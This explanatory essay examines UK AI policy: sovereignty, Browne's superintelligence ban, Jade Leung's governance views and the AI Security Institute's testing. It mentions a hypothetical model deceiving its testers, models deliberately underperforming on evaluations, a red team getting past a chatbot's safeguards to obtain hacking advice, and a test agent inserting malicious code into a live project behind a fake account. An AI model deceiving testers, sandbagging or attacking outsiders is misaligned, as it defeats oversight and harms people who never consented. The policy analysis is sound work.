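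Three months later, Kendall (2026) developed this into a theory of sovereignty in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave on 28 April at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. She said that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60% a year before, but did not name the companies or her source. This figure for companies is easy to confuse with one for countries that Narayan gave in July, when he said that the United States had 75% of the world's data centre capacity.

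Kendall defined AI sovereignty for Britain as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience in key national strategic priorities". She said some countries take the term to mean building everything at home, from energy and chips to models, but she rejected that approach for Britain. Britain would keep buying the best foreign technology, but it would also make itself "an indispensable partner", so that other countries had a reason to take its interests into account.

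Her main instrument was Sovereign AI, the investment unit that Clifford had recommended and she had launched that month. Besides investing in British companies, it offered them free time on the largest public supercomputers, visa decisions within one working day, and help winning government contracts. The Ministry of Defence had set aside £400 million for British innovation. The unit's first two direct investments were in Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure, and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, a leading scientist from DeepMind.

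Kendall also announced a hardware plan for June. She expected the market for AI chips to reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, when a 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue, but she did not explain how Britain would reach 5%. She had £100 million for Aria's work on new kinds of computing, half of it for a laboratory where startups could prove that their chips worked. She thought newcomers had a chance because different AI tasks increasingly need different chips. Her best evidence that Britain could succeed was Arm, whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone, although the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of the company.

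The rest of the plan depended on other "middle powers", countries with advanced technology that are much weaker than the United States or China. Britain already had agreements with Germany, France, Canada and Japan. Kendall wanted to go further by investing jointly with such countries in the parts of AI where they had an advantage, and by sharing methods for testing models. Thirteen of them were already discussing similar joint investment in quantum technology. She denied that any of this would weaken the relationship with the United States.

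Narayan described the same policy to MPs as a ladder. On the bottom rung, Britain gets enough of what it cannot make. He said he had negotiated for 100,000 of the processors that train and run AI models to come to Britain. On the next rung, Britain finds more than one supplier, and at the top it builds its own products in a few fields, such as chips for running finished models and AI for discovering drugs. Shortly before his promotion, he told Koopman (2026), in *'Fantastic news' as Burnham brings Britain's AI minister into Cabinet*, that the nations which pull ahead "master the defining currency of their age", the same words Kendall had used at RUSI. The policy has continued since she left, and Narayan is now in charge of it.

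The ladder shows more clearly than Kendall's speeches how dependent Britain will remain. Narayan told MPs that chips account for 70% to 75% of a data centre's value and that nearly all of that money goes abroad. More data centres therefore mean more foreign chips, at least for the three to five years he thought Britain would need to make its own. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, has argued that American companies gain most from the cheap electricity in the AI Growth Zones. Narayan replied that British companies also need computing power nearby. That is reasonable, but it concerns growth more than leverage. A data centre full of imported chips gives Britain no leverage, because other countries would not miss it if Britain withheld it.

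### Two meanings of control

Kendall said at RUSI that "we must have greater control", meaning that Britain should have more say over a technology that a few foreign companies own. When AI researchers talk about control, they usually mean people's ability to direct an AI system, notice when it goes wrong and correct it. Rough (2026) describes a similar aim in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, writing that technical safety work has tried to make systems reliable, secure and likely to behave as instructed.

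A country can have sovereignty over an AI model without anyone being able to control how the model behaves, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a British company trains a model on British chips in a data centre in Wales, but the model begins to deceive its testers and the company cannot train it to stop. Britain would have all the sovereignty Kendall asked for, but nobody would control the model. An American model might do exactly what its users ask, but Britain would lack sovereignty over it if the US government could cut off British access overnight.

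Almost everything in Kendall's two speeches concerns national control: the fund, the chips, the middle powers and the warning against relying on other countries. The passages on AISI come closer to what researchers mean by control, since testing is how people find out whether a model follows instructions, but at RUSI she presented AISI mainly as a national strength that allies would value. She closed with a choice between shaping AI and being "left at its mercy and whim". In context, this is a warning about falling behind, because she had just said that a retreat would leave AI for other nations to exploit, though the phrase alone sounds like a warning about uncontrollable machines.

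Kendall responded similarly in her evidence to the Lords, when Baroness Nicholson of Winterbourne told her that the government could not control AI and that "at the moment its owners do not control it". Kendall talked about growth zones and jobs in former industrial areas. She did not address control, but Nicholson's actual question was about workers left behind.

In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. National control can help, because a government can order a company on its own soil to stop. Narayan made this point in July when he said that having none of the leading developers in Britain limited what ministers could do. But the government needs a law that lets it give such an order, and Kendall's programme did not include one.

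### What Kendall and Narayan said about frontier risk

Kendall's clearest public warnings were about cyberattacks. In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, she wrote an open letter to businesses. At RUSI she said that Mythos could find previously unknown weaknesses in software, which AISI had confirmed, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since shown similar abilities. Freely available models were not far behind. She said the trend had "profound implications for our national security". If anything, she understated the problem, because criminals can use a downloadable model without any company watching for misuse.

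Kendall did not mention biological weapons or the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system in either speech. Kyle had called loss of control "catastrophic" in Munich fourteen months earlier. Kendall was more trusting of the people who build AI. She told the Lords committee that the most ambitious were often the most responsible, because they knew the technology would succeed only if the public felt that safeguards were in place. This commercial motive for caution is weakest when a company fears that a rival will release first.

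Narayan discussed the worst cases more openly. In July Maynard read to him from a government report, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which warned of "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. Narayan called that outcome "pretty low-probability" but said he took it very seriously because the harm would be so great. He said AISI was studying loss of control, but Britain could not rely only on assessing models. When Maynard said Britain could not stop a dangerous model from being released, Narayan agreed. "We cannot stop those models," he said, and called the risks from them the most important set of risks facing the country.

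Narayan's account of the risks was much the same after his promotion. In late September Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, asked him about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Narayan said that ministers had to take such warnings from inside the laboratories seriously, and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". He worried most about cyberattacks, but also about biological and chemical weapons and about models that "go beyond what humans have asked them to do", though he thought several unlikely steps would have to follow before these led to human extinction.

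On 2 December, two days after Burnham's statement, Lynch (2026) reported in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* that Narayan had suggested he was worried about extinction too. Narayan may not have changed his mind about the odds. A person can think extinction unlikely and still worry about it, and he had said something close to this in July.

### Des Browne's proposal to ban superintelligence

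Des Browne, a Labour defence secretary in the 2000s, thinks the government has the wrong idea of sovereignty. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that "true AI sovereignty" means keeping humanity in control of AI. He wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people in every field) at home, then gather a coalition of states to ban it everywhere.

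Browne worked for years on nuclear disarmament, and he bases his case on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. Today's leading AI scientists, he writes, have made no such reassuring calculation and see no technical means of controlling a system more intelligent than its makers. A bomb also cannot copy itself or resist being switched off. Browne overstates the agreement among scientists, since Rough describes continuing disputes over what the risks are and how likely they are. But his argument depends only on there being a serious chance that the worried scientists are right.

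Kendall responded to calls to "Pause AI" by saying that a pause would be "a double betrayal", of British talent and of British interests, and would leave the technology for other nations to exploit. This does not answer Browne's proposal, which would ban only one kind of system that does not yet exist and would let the hospitals and startups she was defending carry on as before. They also disagree about what a rival would gain. Kendall would be right to fear being left behind if another country could build superintelligence and direct it. Browne thinks even rival governments could agree on a ban, because the country that built superintelligence first would have no advantage to exploit if nobody could direct it. He says less about how they would check that everyone was obeying the ban, or how to distinguish superintelligence from a very capable model.

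According to Breese, Narayan took a different line at the Labour conference, saying Britain had already "effectively banned" superintelligence. He said it lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Neither amounts to a ban. Copyright law restricts copying other people's work without permission, so a developer who paid for licences could go ahead, however dangerous the result. The shortage of energy and data centres is a practical obstacle that Narayan's own AI Growth Zones are meant to remove.

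## Jade Leung on who should govern and test advanced AI

The dispute over the promised AI law was partly about whether a dangerous model's developer or the state should make the final decision about it. Leung had been working on a broader version of that question since at least 2018. She helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and led its research before joining OpenAI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. Her published record on frontier risk is longer than Clifford's, Kyle's or Kendall's, and it starts with an argument that companies should lead.

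### The 2018 talk

In a 2018 talk, transcribed as *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Leung (2019) defined governance as the norms, processes and institutions that steer people and organisations towards solving a shared problem. This includes setting rules, agreeing on measurements, getting commitments and checking that everyone keeps them. By this definition, a company can do some governing without any law.

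She first argued that states are ill-equipped to lead while the rules for AI are still taking shape. She accepted the usual arguments that states have political legitimacy, that only they can pass laws, and that they have a mandate to provide public goods. But laws treat a technology as fixed while it keeps changing, and a national government has little control over a global problem. Governments also lacked the expertise to judge where AI was heading. She expected them either to clamp down early out of fear or to do "too little too late".

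Leung next argued that private laboratories were better placed because they were building the technology, so they had the experts and saw changes first, and because they were used to working across many countries. This is an argument about ability, and a laboratory might understand AI better than any government but still use that knowledge badly.

Her third proposition was that the profit motive gave laboratories reasons to act for the public good. A company that ignored public concerns risked expensive regulation, such as the product bans and export controls that American biotechnology firms had faced. It could also lose customers and staff, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft had recently been reminded by protests over their AI work. Companies also needed a stable world in which to sell their products.

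Leung's best example was the firms that make DNA to order. They voluntarily began screening customers for malicious intent, and the US government adopted the practice a couple of years later. This shows that companies can act before governments do, but these firms risked less by being cautious than an AI developer does. A DNA company that turns away a suspicious customer loses a sale, while a developer that holds back a model may lose its lead to a rival. The need for a stable world doesn't remove that problem, because a reckless company still benefits from other companies' caution.

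Leung said that companies' interests could diverge from the public's, that companies could not legislate, and that outsiders would have to monitor them. She wanted a system led by the private sector but "publicly engaged and publicly accountable". When an audience member objected that AI laboratories are not democratic, she replied that it might be worth giving up some democracy for speed and better-designed rules. She called the question of what the public could do if a laboratory went wrong "a problem that I haven't figured out how to solve". Eight years later, MPs found much the same gap in British law.

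She gave another reason for doubt on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* in 2019. Competition, she said, encourages firms and nations to take larger risks and think less about the common good. If so, the laboratories closest to the frontier may have the weakest incentives to be careful. She also worried that researchers like her were dealing too much with a few sympathetic laboratories, though she was unsure what they should do instead.

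A colleague at GovAI later said that circumstances had changed since the talk. The European Commission had proposed broad AI legislation, companies and governments were under more pressure to act, and people had a better idea of what sensible policy was. The colleague was therefore less persuaded by the first two propositions. On the third, the colleague agreed that companies had some reasons to behave well but was not sure that these outweighed their other incentives, and doubted that Leung had ever thought they did.

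### The 2023 papers and how an evaluation works

Leung was at OpenAI when she co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, both published in 2023. Each had more than twenty authors, so they are weaker evidence of her personal views than the talk, but she did put her name to a much larger role for the state.

*Frontier AI Regulation* argues that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly. The paper calls self-regulation an important first step but argues that governments will have to intervene. It recommends that they develop safety standards, require developers to register and report their activities, and make sure that developers comply, perhaps by licensing frontier models. It also recommends that developers assess the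 risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, base the release decision on the results and keep watching for new dangers afterwards. The paper warns that bad regulation could hold back innovation.

*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* describes two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations measure whether a model could do serious harm, for instance by carrying out a cyberattack. Alignment evaluations look at whether the model is inclined to use such abilities in ways its developers did not intend. The paper recommends treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if it were misused or misaligned, even if it behaves well in tests.

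Testing should begin before a large training run, when a developer can check smaller models for early signs of trouble. If worrying abilities appear during training, the developer can pause or change its methods. The developer's staff and outside evaluators test the model again before release. The developer can then release it widely, give it to a few users under tighter safeguards, or hold it back. Testing continues after release because people find new uses for a model and connect it to new tools.

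An evaluation can inform this decision, but somebody still has to decide whether, for example, a model that completes half the steps of a simulated cyberattack is too dangerous. Testers can also prove that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do it, but failing to do so doesn't prove that it is unable, because they may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

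### What changed after Leung joined the government

Leung took a large pay cut to move from OpenAI to AISI. In 2024 she told Perrigo, who profiled her for TIME, that she wanted "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people" to make decisions about how AI is governed. She said that, "by definition", people outside the companies developing the models had to make those decisions.

In 2018 Leung was willing to trade some democracy for the companies' speed and expertise. By 2024 she was putting public representation first. The two positions are easier to reconcile if she always meant companies to lead only at the start, as the wording of her first proposition suggests. Even so, her later statement rules out the trade-off she had defended in the talk.

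Leung still worried about slow governments in May 2026, when she told The New York Times in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that what kept her up at night was "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments". This is close to her first proposition of 2018, but she now drew a different conclusion from it. If governments know too little about AI, one remedy is to let companies lead. Another is to hire people who understand it, which she had spent the previous two and a half years doing.

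In her 2024 statement, Leung asked for more than the AI Security Institute can deliver. On its website, the institute describes its access to companies as a way to "support their safety-related decisions", which leaves those decisions with the companies. Leung's advice to Starmer is not public, so it is not known whether she pressed him to change this. The Cabinet Office described her advice only as work on national security, economic growth and the public sector. Her papers show what she supported in 2023, but she may not have given Starmer the same advice.

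### AISI's record

AISI is unusually large for a public body of its kind, with a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. According to The New York Times, its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth as much. Pay is a weakness, since most staff can earn no more than £145,000 while AI companies offer packages worth millions, which many staff have turned down.

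When Perrigo profiled Leung in 2024, AISI had completed two pre-release tests of models, including one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The New York Times. One of its teams tries to get past the safeguards meant to make models refuse dangerous requests. It did so with OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. AISI gives such findings to the developers, who try to fix the problem and report back.

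This is good evidence that outside testers find faults that companies miss, or at least have not fixed. It also shows that a bad result does little to stop a release, since all the leading models AISI tested had major safety gaps and are on sale anyway.

AISI's best-known work is on Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public because it feared the model's hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with early access. It published its results on 13 April, six days after the announcement (AI Security Institute, 2026). It tested Mythos on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to find hidden data, and on simulations of longer attacks. Mythos continued the improvement seen in earlier models on the challenges and did significantly better than them on the simulations.

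The simulations matter more, because a real attacker has to link many steps together. One of AISI's simulations is a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The New York Times reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. That does not prove they could break into a well-defended company, where staff might notice the attack and respond.

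Two days after these results, Kendall and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, warned businesses in the open letter *AI cyber threats* (2026) that AI models were becoming capable of work that had required rare expertise. By the end of the month, Kendall had told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from AISI (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Leung had already visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the next year.

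Geoffrey Irving makes a further case for public research in *Reflections on AISI*. When he left DeepMind for AISI, he expected most useful safety research to stay inside the companies, a view he now calls "a bad take". Some work needs a company's full access to its models, but he thinks company researchers tend to pursue a narrow range of approaches, partly through groupthink, and that those approaches may not be enough. Irving worked at AISI for two years and admires it, so he is not neutral, though he is criticising his own earlier opinion.

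### The limits of testing by consent

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, compared AISI's work to crash-testing a car or trialling a new drug. The comparison fits the tests themselves, but a regulator can keep a drug off the market if it fails its trials. AISI has no regulatory power and has to ask developers for the models it tests.

In early September 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time AISI had been left out of Anthropic's pre-release evaluations. The government replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the week before, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. However, testing GPT-6 Astra would not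 help AISI much in assessing Mythos 5.1.

Later that month the American government sought to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI saw them, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. By then Anthropic had declined for the second time within a month to submit a model, Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On 12 October Narayan said that AISI would keep its access after all, Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

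So in practice, AISI needs Washington's goodwill as well as the companies'. The episode also weakens part of Leung's 2018 argument. She had contrasted global companies with governments confined to their own borders, but one government could still tell these companies to wait.

The public cannot easily judge what AISI learns from the access it gets. In December 2025 AISI published a report on trends in frontier AI. Leung called it "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far" in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals.

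Accounts of what AISI gets to see also differ. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and create their top models, while AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies explain their general methods but withhold the details. Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that AISI published technical guidance in October on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. Developers can ignore this guidance unless a law requires them to follow it.

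### The July 2026 test

One of AISI's tests went wrong in July 2026. An AI agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created a fake account to support its claims. A computer science student in Dallas noticed and at first thought he was dealing with a scammer, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyber Attack Exposed by American Student* (2026). AISI later confirmed that the agent was part of a cybersecurity exercise.

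The agent reached the project through GitHub, a public website where programmers share code, so AISI's safety test exposed outsiders to an attempted attack. Testing an agent on the live internet may give a more realistic picture of its abilities, but testers also have to keep it away from people who never agreed to take part.

Leung was AISI's chief technology officer at the time, and her main duties in 2024 had included designing and overseeing evaluations, but that does not establish what part she had in this evaluation.

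On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had taken almost two months to answer his committee's July request for a meeting. AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. Byrne said this was not how he expected public institutions to work with Parliament. Leung had wanted a body that represented people, and MPs can hardly hold AISI to that if they cannot get a meeting.
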